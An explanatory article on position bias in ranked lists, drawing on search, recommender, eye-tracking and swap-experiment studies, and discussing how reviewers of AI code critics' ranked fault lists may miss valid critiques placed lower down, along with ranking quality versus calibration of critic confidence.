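# Position bias in ranked lists, and what it means for people who review AI critiques

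## What is position bias, and why does it matter for a list of AI critiques?

Position bias is the effect that an item's place in a list has on whether people look at it, choose it or accept it, when the item itself stays the same. Most of the evidence comes from search engines and from recommender systems, which suggest articles or products. In both, people favour the top entries "regardless of the items' actual relevance" (*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, 2018).

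Software developers now work with another kind of ranked list, made by an AI critic, which is a model that lists possible faults in a piece of work for a person to check. Each claimed fault is a critique, and a critique is valid if the fault is real. The reviewer is the person who reads the critiques and decides which to accept.

Suppose an AI critic lists five faults in a code change, and the only real bug is fourth on the list. The reviewer checks the first two, finds a quibble about naming and a bug that doesn't exist, and approves the change. Lists of this length are common. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a service in which several AI agents inspect each proposed change, reports an average of 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines. A human still decides whether to approve each change.

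The reviewer may never have read the fourth critique. Researchers call it examination when a reader actually looks at an item on the page. Or the reviewer may have read the critique and dismissed it, reasoning that the critic would have ranked a serious fault higher. This is called trust bias, where people accept examined items more readily because they are ranked higher. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) describes users who click on high-ranked items against their own preferences because they trust the ranking.

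Or the two weak critiques at the top had already settled the reviewer's opinion of the change. This would be a primacy effect, in which people give more weight to what they see first, or remember it better, even when they have seen everything. The effect can occur without a ranked list. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, gave 278 people AI summaries and user reviews of products in varying order. Whichever source came first anchored people's judgement, and only user reviews could shift a judgement that was already anchored.

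Researchers also measure different outcomes. Eye tracking records what people look at, while click logs and acceptance records show what they choose. In code review, the outcome that matters is whether the final verdict is right, which here means keeping the bug out of the product. A reviewer can skip the fourth critique and still catch the bug by reading the code, or read all five critiques and reject the valid one. So evidence that people look less at lower items does not by itself show that their verdicts are worse. If the ranking is good, it is even sensible to start at the top and stop early, because the skipped items are mostly noise.

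### Why raw clicks and acceptances mislead

Rankers try to put good items near the top, and people then choose those items more often. Records of these choices alone don't show how much of the effect is due to merit and how much to position. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) argues that a search result's raw click rate means little because it depends on both the result's relevance and its position.

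A click model is a formula for the probability of a click, given an item's merit and its position. The simplest kind multiplies the chance that a reader examines a given rank by the chance that a reader who examines the item wants it. The same model can be applied to an AI critic whose logs show that reviewers accept 60% of the critiques at rank 1 and 15% of those at rank 4. Perhaps every reviewer reads everything and the rank-4 critiques are a quarter as acceptable (1 × 0.15). Or perhaps the critiques are equally good and only a quarter of reviewers read as far as rank 4 (0.25 × 0.60). Both explanations predict 15% acceptance at rank 4, so collecting more logs of the same kind will not help determine which is correct.

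Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove a general version of this for a type of click model that is common in industry. Their model adds a position term to a merit term and converts the sum into a probability:

P(click) = σ(position term for rank k + merit of the item)

Here σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the items at rank 4 never appear at any other rank. Adding any amount to the position term for rank 4 and subtracting the same amount from the merit of every item there leaves the predicted clicks unchanged, so infinitely many splits between position and merit fit the data. If one item appears at both rank 1 and rank 4, we can no longer adjust the two ranks separately, because the item has the same merit at both. Not every item has to appear at every rank, as long as a chain of shared items connects all the ranks.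 Without such a chain, we can use sufficiently similar items at different ranks to separate position from merit approximately, provided that similar items have similar merit.

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, by Radlinski and Joachims, shows how misleading raw click rates can be. The researchers ran a search engine over a large archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result in only about 5% of queries. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more than 5% of the time. Anyone comparing only these two click rates would conclude that the fiftieth result tends to be better than the fifth.

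Search and recommendation researchers have dealt with position bias by swapping or shuffling items. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this with AI critiques. The closest is *Think Before You Accept* (2026), which showed students four sound and four flawed AI writing suggestions in an interleaved sequence, but it randomised only the format in which students decided.

Position bias also matters for the figures collected from AI critics in use. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the same service, says every comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and that the company uses the counts to tune the system. If reviewers vote mostly on the findings they see first, those counts partly measure position. The launch announcement also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but incorrect findings that engineers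 never opened would go unmarked.

### How an AI critic's list is made

Making more claims can help an AI critic catch more bugs, even when the list grows longer than a person wants to read. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 at OpenAI to find faults in code that other models had written. The more claims the critic made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, but it also produced more nitpicks and invented bugs. To address this, the researchers sampled 28 critiques per problem, each a whole text containing several claimed faults. They picked one using a formula that added a predicted human rating to a bonus for each passage of code the critique highlighted. Raising the bonus caught more real bugs but also produced more false ones.

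That method chooses among whole texts. Many later systems score each claimed fault separately and sort the faults, which is how ranks arise. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, describe one in detail, built for a company with nearly 400 million daily users. It works like this:

1. A program cuts the changed lines out of the codebase along with other code they depend on, and a language model writes comments on each slice.
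2. The model scores each comment from 1 to 7 on three questions: whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake, and how severe the problem is. A 7 is the good end of the scale, meaning a real and severe fault.
3. The system discards every comment that scores 4 or below on the nitpick question or the fake-problem question.
4. It sorts the rest by severity and keeps only the top few.
5. Where several models have reviewed the same code, another model merges their comments and drops any that only one of them raised. A further model then goes back to the code, scores the survivors again and filters once more.

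The team chose the threshold of 4 using its own judgement, backed by feedback from developers in a pilot, and did not learn it from data.

They tested the system on 45 past faults that had cost the company money, and counted how often the relevant bug was still in the list after each step. These are the results for a single reviewing model, LLaMA 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, on slices that trace the variables a change affects, averaged over three runs:

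| What remains in the list | Key bugs still included | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| After discarding low scores | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| Top ten by severity | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Top five | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Top three | 17.8% | 90.0% |

Discarding the low-scoring comments loses few real bugs. Cutting the list from ten comments to three loses nearly half of the remaining bugs, from roughly fifteen to eight, because the severity score ranked those bugs fourth or lower. A reviewer who is shown all ten critiques but stops after three misses the same bugs.

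The false alarm rate looks very bad and barely changes, largely because of how Lu and colleagues define it. They count every comment unrelated to the recorded fault as a false alarm, even a correct remark about another bug. A code change scores 100% if the system comments on it but misses the key bug. Shortening the list therefore lowers the rate for some changes but raises it to 100% for others. The later steps do reduce false alarms, but they also lose key bugs. With three reviewing models, each limited to its top five comments, the merged list included 31.1% of the key bugs and had a false alarm rate of 87.8%. The final re-scoring reduced false alarms to 75.4% and key bugs to 20.0%.

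LLaMA 3.1 is a 2024 model and current critics run on much stronger ones, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many bugs a critic finds today. The procedure is less outdated. Anthropic says that its agents look for different classes of problem in parallel, that a verification step checks the candidates against the code's behaviour, and that the system then removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. Users can ask it to list only a few minor findings, for example five, and give just a count of the rest.

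A critique's rank can depend on where the reviewer reads it. Lu and colleagues' system attaches each comment to the line of code it concerns. Anthropic's system does this too, and also produces a summary table sorted by severity. A reviewer scrolling through the code sees the findings in the order of the files, while one who opens the table sees them in the critic's order, so the same finding can be first in one and seventh in the other.

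### Ranking quality and calibration

Whether favouring the top of the list does harm depends on ranking quality, which is how reliably the critic places valid or serious critiques above invalid or trivial ones. A critique can be valid without being serious. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a model list every issue it saw in a code change, most important first. In one case, a developer had added a constant whose name began with an underscore, against Go's naming conventions. The model's first critique made the reasonable suggestion of adding a comment to explain the constant. The naming fault, which the human reviewer had raised and the developer went on to fix, came second. The researchers advise practitioners to use such models to find issues, but warn, "do not trust the model's ranking".

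Many critics could also attach a confidence to each critique, and that raises a separate matter. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency: of the critiques marked 80%, about 80% should turn out valid. It is quite possible to have good ranking quality with terrible calibration. Take a critic that produces equal numbers of critiques at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Share actually valid | Gap |
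| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 60% | 39 points |
| 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| 90% | 20% | 70 points |

The levels are in the right order, so a reviewer with time for only a third of the critiques should read those marked 99%. But the numbers are wrong by about 55 points on average. A reviewer who trusts them and accepts everything above 85% will accept every critique, even though 60% are false.

Now suppose a critic gives each of the same critiques a 40% chance of being valid. It is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of them are valid, but its scores can't help a reviewer decide which to read first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

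The usual measure of order is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect ordering gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, raising every confidence by the same amount doesn't change it. The critic in the table gets about 0.69, well short of 1 even though its confidence levels are in the right order, because some of its 99% critiques are false and some of its 90% critiques are true. If a list contains one critique from each level, and their validity is independent, then in about one list out of five the top critique is false while at least one below it is real. A reviewer who stops after the first entry in such a list misses a real bug, even though the list is correctly ordered.

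Real models show the same separation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 made 554 decisions in a placement task with a mean confidence of 97%, but only 53% of them were correct. Rescaling the confidences lowered the mean to 53% but did not measurably change how well they ranked correct decisions above incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.62 after, a difference within the noise.

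Even when a model is well calibrated, filtering its answers by confidence can remove many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model whose confidence is well calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by dropping low-confidence answers, the model has to discard more than half of its correct ones.

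## Where do people look in a ranked list?

People reading a page of search results usually start at the top, look at the first two results about equally often, and pay much less attention to the rest. Researchers know this from eye tracking, which measures where people look far more directly than click logs do.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker films a person's eyes and works out which point on the screen they are looking at. When people look over a page, their eyes rest on one spot, jump to another and rest again. Each rest is called a fixation, and on a results page it lasts about 200 to 300 milliseconds. The jumps last only 40 to 50 milliseconds, too short to take in much, so researchers mostly count fixations. They draw a box around each item on the page and record which box each fixation falls in, how long it lasts and what the person looked at before and after.

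Researchers choose what counts as looking. In *RecGaze*, a public set of eye-tracking data on people choosing films, De Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues (2025) discarded every fixation shorter than 60 milliseconds. Later work on the same data treats an item as examined if at least one remaining fixation lands on it, so a glance at a film poster counts the same as half a minute spent reading the film's description. Kang, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* that a model could treat skimming and careful reading as separate events.

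Eye trackers also miss some looks. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they used Google. In 9% of the cases where people clicked the first result, the tracker had recorded no look at it. The researchers attribute such gaps to the tracker's limited accuracy and perhaps to peripheral vision.

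People can also miss something in plain view. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes an experiment in which radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla into a few of the slides, and only four of the 24 radiologists noticed it.

People don't want everything they look at. *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) analysed 2,776 searches on real Google pages. People looked at 99.7% of the ad strips at the top of the page but only 55% of the ordinary results, yet the strips received about 10% of the clicks and the ordinary results 81%. The strips are large and always visible without scrolling, which partly explains why people looked at them so often. So a fixation on a critique would show that the reviewer had a chance to read it, but would give little evidence of whether they understood or believed it.

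### Ten links on a page

*Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (Granka, Joachims and Gay, 2004) was one of the first eye-tracking studies of web search. The researchers gave American undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google. Five required finding a particular homepage and five required finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The researchers recruited 36 students, obtained complete eye data for 26, and analysed behaviour in 397 queries up to the first click.

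The students took 7.78 seconds on average to pick a result, and about 11 seconds on the hardest questions. They spent almost the same time on the first and second results, although they clicked the first much more often. They spent much less time on the third.

The edge of the screen also mattered. The screen usually fitted only the first five or six results, and both viewing time and clicks dipped around the sixth and seventh. Only one person clicked the seventh. Results 6 to 10, below the edge, received roughly equal attention, so Granka and colleagues infer that rank has less influence once somebody starts scrolling.

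The 2007 article by Joachims and colleagues has more detail on what people viewed. It almost certainly describes the same students as the earlier paper, so the agreement between the two is not a replication. Its totals are slightly different (34 recruits, with usable recordings from 29), but the mean age of 20.3, the 19 men and 15 women, and the 31 people who mainly used Google all match.

The students looked at the first and second results on nearly the same share of pages. They reached both within their first two or three fixations, and there was a long gap before they reached the third. This table shows how often they had looked at each result before clicking on the first, third or fifth:

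| Result viewed | Before clicking result 1 | Before clicking result 3 | Before clicking result 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.6% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 95.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 21.7% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 18.2% |

Students who clicked the first result had looked at the second a little over half the time and at the fourth about one time in six. In general, they looked at the result just below their choice about half the time. The exception was at the edge of the screen, where students who clicked the fifth result had looked at the sixth only 18% of the time. That last figure is unreliable, because every percentage in the final column is a multiple of one eleventh, so the column is probably based on only eleven clicks.

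The students also didn't look at some of the results above the one they clicked, although the tracker must have missed some looks. Like Klöckner and colleagues in 2004, Joachims and colleagues saw that most people scan down the list and click the first result that looks promising enough, without exploring much below it. But people adapt to what they find. When the researchers secretly reversed Google's order, students looked further down the page.

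### How layout and task change the scan

In *What Are You Looking For?*, Cutrell and Guan (2007) tracked 22 people through 12 tasks on MSN Search while varying the length of the snippet, the short extract shown with each result. Longer snippets helped people looking for a fact but hindered those looking for a particular site. These participants also looked further down the list than the students had. Even when they clicked the first or second result, they had usually looked at the first four. They went through about eight results before giving up on a page and changing the query.

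*SearchGazer* (Papoutsaki, Laskey and Huang, 2017) repeated the main part of this study with 36 online workers, using ordinary webcams and Bing pages with eight results. Viewing time again fell with rank, at a similar rate. The workers took longer to reach the lower results, reaching the eighth after 14.2 seconds on average. Webcam tracking is coarse. Its average error was about four degrees of visual angle in an earlier test, compared with less than one degree for the tracker used in *RecGaze*. It can confirm the overall decline but can't identify single fixations.

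The same position can get different amounts of attention. Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell (2010), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Random*, showed 38 people results pages whose ads were either relevant to the query or irrelevant. People gave the top ads about twice as much visual attention when the ads were relevant as when they were irrelevant, and gave less to the ordinary results. When ad quality varied at random from task to task, people paid little attention even to the relevant ads, apparently because they had learned that the spot was not worth checking. People also spent longer on the page when they needed a fact than when they needed a site, and most of the extra time went to the ordinary results.

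Papoutsaki and colleagues also tried to repeat this experiment and often got quite different results for the effect of ad quality. They suspect that webcams are too imprecise to detect the effect, and they used only 12 of the original 32 queries. Their results are therefore only weak evidence against the original finding, but they don't confirm it either.

Averages also hide differences between people. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Abualsaud gave people results pages with a single relevant document and varied its rank. The lower the relevant document ranked, the more often people abandoned the page, and they decided quickly. There seemed to be two types of user, and the type that gave up more readily also found answers faster.

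Search pages have changed since 2004, and many now put an AI-written answer above the links. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tested in the laboratory how people read such pages. According to a summary by the company Airgentic, *Search behaviour may not be changing as much as we think*, people still concentrated on the top left of the page, where the AI's answer now often appears.

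### Rows of films instead of a list

Streaming services arrange films in carousels, themed rows that people can swipe sideways. Few researchers had studied how people read carousels, so the people who built click models and quality measures for carousels borrowed assumptions from web search. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) tested four of these assumptions and rejected all of them.

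Kang and colleagues used the *RecGaze* data. In that study, 87 people in Bratislava and Amsterdam each went through 30 screens, choosing any film they would like to watch. A screen had ten rows, one per genre, with 15 films in each. Each row showed five films at a time, and an arrow brought up the next five. Only the top three rows were visible at first. Films within a row ran from most to least popular, but the rows were in random order. After dropping screens with mistaken clicks, the researchers had 2,375 left, with one click on each.

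The first assumption was the F-pattern, also known as the golden triangle, in which people look most at the top left and less at items further down or to the right. This pattern held down the page but not across it. People looked at the first film in the top row on 91% of screens, and at the first film in the sixth row on 57%. Within the top row, viewing fell to 79% for the second film and then rose to 84% for the fifth. Once people had moved on to the next five films, they looked more at those on the right.

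*Riding the Carousel* (De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) explains the behaviour after a swipe by the position of the arrow. It is on the right, so people's eyes are already there, and they look at whichever film slides into that place. The paper describes the pattern in the first five columns of the same data as broadly F-shaped. Both papers find that people work their way down the rows, so they disagree mostly about how strictly to define an F. People seldom skipped a row; for most rows, there was about one skip for every ten moves to a neighbouring row.

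What people looked at before they clicked contradicted the second assumption, that they read each row from left to right and stop at the first film they like. They had looked at nearly all the first five films in every row above the one they clicked. In the clicked row, they had looked at nearly all the visible five, including films to the right of their choice. Kang and colleagues call this an L-pattern, with the first five columns as the upright and the clicked row as the foot. People also often looked at the rows below. Some positions received few or no clicks, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate their figures from neighbouring positions. The model matched the raw figures closely where there were at least ten clicks (a correlation of 0.95), but the pattern for films beyond the first five depends more heavily on the model.

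The third assumption matters most for click models. The examination hypothesis holds that once a person has examined an item, the chance of a click depends on the item alone:

P(click | examined, item, position) = P(click | examined, item)

The simplest click model relies on this. Each film appeared in only one place, so Kang and colleagues couldn't compare the same film in two positions. They relied on the random order of the rows instead. If the hypothesis is true, films in the second column should attract about the same share of clicks from people who examined them, whichever row they are in. The researchers compared the top row with the sixth:

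| Place in the row | Click rate when examined, row 1 | Click rate when examined, row 6 | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% (101 of 2,157) | 3.4% (47 of 1,363) | 0.076 |
| 2 | 3.9% (74 of 1,880) | 1.3% (16 of 1,226) | under 0.001 |
| 3 | 3.3% (62 of 1,895) | 1.5% (18 of 1,183) | 0.003 |
| 4 | 2.4% (47 of 1,952) | 2.0% (23 of 1,141) | 0.479 |
| 5 | 2.0% (39 of 1,995) | 2.2% (24 of 1,097) | 0.661 |

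The differences in the second and third places are statistically significant after correcting for five comparisons. Kang and colleagues reject the hypothesis for these data and say that the effect looks much like trust bias.

That conclusion is less secure than the p-values suggest. Every participant saw the same 30 screens, so each position held only 30 different films, however many people took part. A few unusually appealing films in the second position of the top row could have raised that position's click rate. The test compares total clicks and doesn't account for differences in the films' appeal.

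Also, each screen ended with one click. People who chose early never reached row 6, and those who reached it had often looked at dozens of films but could still pick only one. If they compared films before choosing, as the L-pattern suggests, each film in row 6 had more competition, so its click rate would be lower even if nobody cared about rank. The difference, if real, is a problem for click models whatever its cause, but it is weak evidence that people trusted the top row.

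The last assumption was that people read a row's title to decide whether its films are worth looking at. But they looked at the top row's title on only 26% of screens, and at its first film on 91%. The title was the first thing they looked at in 2% of cases for the top row and 15% for the bottom row.

The titles may still have had an effect. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues note that people may see a title in peripheral vision without fixating on it. People also moved from genres they disliked to genres they liked more often than the reverse (8,901 moves against 7,754), so they were picking up the genre somehow, perhaps from the posters. The 2026 analysis covers only free browsing, where people spent an average of 57 seconds on a screen. When the *RecGaze* researchers told people which film to find and its genre, people took 11.6 seconds. Titles may well be more useful in that kind of search.

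### From ten links to a handful of critiques

A reviewer who opens an AI critic's list will probably start at the top too. The edge of the screen could matter even more than it does in search, because only two or three critiques may fit at once if each comes with an explanation and a code excerpt. A table with one line per critique avoids this, but the reviewer may have to click to see the details.

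The experiment with unpredictable ads may also be relevant. If the critic's first entry is sometimes a serious bug and sometimes an invented one, reviewers might learn to ignore that entry and miss the serious bugs. This is a guess based on how people look at ads, and reviewers have more reason to keep checking because people lose nothing by ignoring an ad.

Reviewing critiques differs most from search in when people can stop. Someone looking for a ranch's homepage can stop once they have one good link. A reviewer who finds one real bug still has to deal with the remaining critiques, because a second bug could also break the product. Choosing a film is no closer to reviewing, since people may look at dozens of films but need only one.

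Checking a critique can also take much longer than choosing a link, which took the students in 2004 less than eight seconds. Suppose a list has five critiques, and each takes four minutes to check against the code. A reviewer can read all five headings in perhaps 20 seconds, but needs 20 minutes to check every critique. If they have only ten minutes, they might read every heading and check only the first two critiques properly. An eye tracker would then record that they had looked at all five, with no sign of position bias.

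So we can't use the percentages from search pages to estimate how many reviewers reach the fourth critique. Reviewers may stop earlier than searchers because each check takes a lot of work, or they may continue further because the list is short and they are responsible for the result. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to record how long reviewers spend in the code each critique refers to. Logs of how long each file stays on screen during code review are closer to that measure than eye fixations on the list are.

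## How much does position alone change what people click or choose?

People click the same item much more often when it is at the top of a list. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, moved Google's first result down one place in randomly chosen searches, and its click rate fell from 43% to 24%. Other researchers have found position effects, some of them much smaller, in lists of hotels, recommended articles and new research papers. Position sometimes has no effect on what people do after they click.

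### How a swap experiment works

In a swap experiment, researchers show the same item at different ranks to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how often each group clicks it. In the earlier example, reviewers accept 60% of an AI critic's critiques at rank 1 and 15% of those at rank 4. If a programmer swapped the first and fourth critiques in a random half of reviews and position had no effect, reviewers would still accept only 15% of the critiques moved to the top. If the critiques were equally good and position explained the whole gap, they would accept 60%. A figure in between would mean both position and quality matter.

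The random choice is essential. If a coin toss decides which order each person sees, the two groups will on average contain the same kinds of people, looking for the same things, in front of the same items. The effect of the move is then just a subtraction:

effect = click rate of the item in its new place − click rate of the item in its usual place

In the simplest click model, dividing the two rates cancels the item's merit and leaves only how often people examine one place compared with the other. For Google's first result, 24% divided by 43% is 0.56, so under this model people examine the second place about 56% as often as the first. If people also trust the top result more, the ratio reflects both that trust and how often they examine each place.

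A raw click-through curve shows the click rate at each rank without controlling for which items the ranker put there, so it can slope downwards even if people read every list to the end.

Swaps are harder to interpret because they also change an item's neighbours. When Google's first result moves to second place, another result sits above it and may satisfy people before they reach it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues saw signs of this in one rearrangement, where the second result gained clicks, apparently because the third result drew fewer people away from it than the first one normally does. A swap therefore measures the effect of position in a particular list, and that effect depends on the other results.

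### Google results in a different order

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had no access to Google's ranking system, so they changed the page inside people's browsers. They recruited 85 people, who installed a Chrome extension and searched as they normally would between September 2023 and January 2024. For each new search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and showed the results. It kept the same arrangement if someone repeated the search or reloaded the page. After discarding each person's first four days and the pages that the extension couldn't read reliably, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

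Swapping the first two results reduced clicks on the original first result by 44%. Swapping the first and third reduced them by 27 percentage points, to about 16%. Moving the second result to third place reduced its clicks by 39%. In every arrangement, whichever result was at the top got the most clicks.

Merit still mattered, since Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. Position had a larger effect for searches where Google reported more matching pages, perhaps because the top results were then closer in quality. The comparison between searches was not randomised, so it is only suggestive.

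The participants were volunteers the researchers had contacted personally or by email, and they knew what the study was about. The extension sent a record only when somebody clicked, so the rates appear to exclude searches without a click. Neither point undermines the comparison between arrangements, but the starting rate of 43% might differ in another group.

These figures show how unreliable raw curves are. *Device-dependent click-through rate estimation in Google organic search results* gives two of them. In logs that AOL released in 2006, when it used Google's results, the first three results attracted 42.3%, 11.92% and 8.44% of all clicks. In Google's data for a single website in 2022, the site's pages had click rates of 9.28%, 5.82% and 3.11% when they appeared in the first three places. The first set of figures divides by clicks and the second by appearances, so it makes more sense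 to compare how steeply they fall:

| Source | Fall from rank 1 to rank 2 | Fall from rank 1 to rank 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AOL logs, 2006 (raw curve) | 72% | 80% |
| One website, 2022 (raw curve) | 37% | 66% |
| Google swap experiment | 44% | 63% |

The older curve is far steeper than the swap results, as we would expect if Google put better results first. The newer curve happens to be close to the swap results, but it compares searches where the site ranked first with different searches where it ranked second, and people may have wanted different things in each. We could not have told from the curves alone which was closer to the effect of position.

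In a 2017 antitrust case, the European Commission accused Google of placing its own shopping service above rivals. The Commission noted that the top result on a desktop gets about 35% of clicks. It said relevance alone couldn't explain this, because moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss for the same move.

Content above the results also affects clicks. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the researchers compared pages with and without ads and the box. Adding this content and also moving the first result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66%, more than either change did alone.

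### When the whole list is upside down

Swapping neighbours tests small moves between results that are probably similar in quality. For *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane and colleagues (2008) made a much bigger change and turned the entire list upside down. They paid 30 science students in Dublin to answer 16 questions about computing, such as who invented Java, using what the students believed was Google. It was a simulation that returned stored results, sometimes in Google's order and sometimes in reverse. The researchers counted the first result that each student clicked:

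| Result | Share of first clicks at the top | Share of first clicks at the bottom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's first choice | 70% | 10% |
| Google's tenth choice | 41% | 2% |

Moving Google's first choice to the bottom of the list reduced its share of clicks by 60 percentage points. Most students never got far enough down the list to find it, and many clicked a poor result simply because it was at the top. But a result's quality also affected clicks at both the top and the bottom. Google's first choice got five times as many first clicks in last place as its tenth choice did in the same position, so some students must have looked through the list and recognised the better result.

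The researchers asked another 14 students to rank results from the same searches, shown in random order. Their average rankings agreed closely with Google's. So people can generally identify the good results when asked to compare them all, but they often don't make that comparison when they only want an answer.

This study can't separate the effect of moving one result from the effect of moving all the others. Google's tenth-ranked result did well at the top partly because the results just below it were those ranked ninth and eighth. A stronger result just below it might have taken some of those clicks.

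### Recommended articles and hotels

An AI critic's list is often short, and the nearest match in length is a set of six recommended articles. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* analysed about 1.6 million such sets, delivered over five months in 2017 to users of Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a reference manager. The recommender shuffled about half of the recommendations within their sets.

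In the shuffled sets, users clicked the top article more often than average. If position had no effect, each rank would have had about the same click rate. On Sowiport, users clicked the top article 0.189% of the time, 53% more than the average of 0.123%. On JabRef, they clicked it 1.276% of the time, 87% more than the average of 0.683%. These relative differences are large, but the click rates are tiny. The gap between the top and bottom ranks is wider than these figures show, because they compare the top rank with the average of all six.

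JabRef users clicked the top article almost equally often whether the recommender had ranked it first (1.281%) or it had been placed there at random (1.276%). In this case, a raw curve of click rate by position would have made the recommender's ordering look successful, even though position accounted for nearly all the difference in clicks.

Users did care about relevance, however. Sowiport users clicked 0.130% of the articles chosen by the recommender, but only 0.012% of those drawn at random from the whole collection. After shuffling, the article the recommender had ranked most relevant raised the click rate of whichever position it occupied by 29% on average, which was a smaller effect than being listed first among the six plausible articles.

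Two earlier user studies cited by the researchers found weaker position effects or none. Teppan and Zanker encouraged people to examine the list closely and found that an item's appeal mattered more than its place. Zheng and colleagues found that relevance alone determined clicks. Both studies were small, but examining a list closely is more like what an employer asks of a code reviewer than casual browsing is.

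Hotels give a similar result with much more money at stake. Expedia, the travel website, ran an experiment between November 2012 and June 2013 in which some customers saw hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of them with random ordering. Compared with hotels in 21st place or lower, and allowing for differences in price, stars and location, hotels had these advantages:

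| Place in the random order | Extra clicks, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 6.2 |
| 6 to 10 | 2.7 |
| 11 to 15 | 1.4 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.8 |

The average click rate for all hotels in these searches was about 4.4%, so an extra 6.2 points is a big advantage. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so these rates are higher than they would be for all customers. Ursu argues that this doesn't distort the comparison between positions.

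Ursu also expressed the effect in money, using a model that puts a dollar value on the time and effort customers spend looking at each hotel. Moving a hotel one place down the list raised that value by $2.64 on average. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* lowers the estimate to $1.92. The average room cost about $160 a night, so the effect of one place is small, but the effect of 20 places is substantial. Earlier studies without randomly ordered lists had produced estimates as high as $35.

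### New research papers

Economists and physicists also favour whatever comes first, even in lists of research they have professional reasons to follow. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. Until September 2015, the order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, and nobody appears to have tried to influence it. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, treated this order as effectively random and compared papers in the same weekly email, which listed about 20 on average.

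The paper listed first got 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations than the others. The researchers treated differences in logarithms as percentages to get these figures. The exact increases are about 39%, 34% and 31%. The citation estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. The paper listed second had no clear advantage, but the last one also got extra views and downloads.

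The first paper's advantage was only slightly smaller among subscribers with university email addresses. In the researchers' preferred model, it got 28% more views from them and 34% more from subscribers as a whole. The advantage seemed larger when the list was longer than 20 papers and smaller in July and August, when academics may have more time, but the estimates overlap too much to be sure of either difference.

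arXiv, where physicists and other scientists post papers before journals publish them, allows an even clearer comparison between the raw advantage of a top position and the advantage for papers that landed there by accident. It announced each day's papers roughly in order of submission, starting from a deadline at 4 p.m. Eastern time. Each entry included the full abstract, so a normal window showed only the first two. Authors noticed this, and astrophysicists submitted at least five times as many papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in ordinary ten-minute periods.

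This rush spoils any simple comparison, because authors may hurry most with their best work. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) therefore separated papers that arrived just after the deadline from papers whose authors had apparently not tried to be first. Some of these later papers still reached first place, for example because nobody had submitted earlier that day. The table compares the median citations and downloads of first-place papers with those of papers further down:

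| Field | Extra citations, all first-place papers | Extra citations, accidental first place | Extra downloads, accidental first place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 53% |
| High-energy theory | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| High-energy phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 46% |

Papers listed first by accident got between about half and three quarters of the raw citation advantage. The percentages look large partly because the medians are low. In high-energy theory, for example, papers that were first by accident had a median of 11 citations, compared with 8 for papers lower down.

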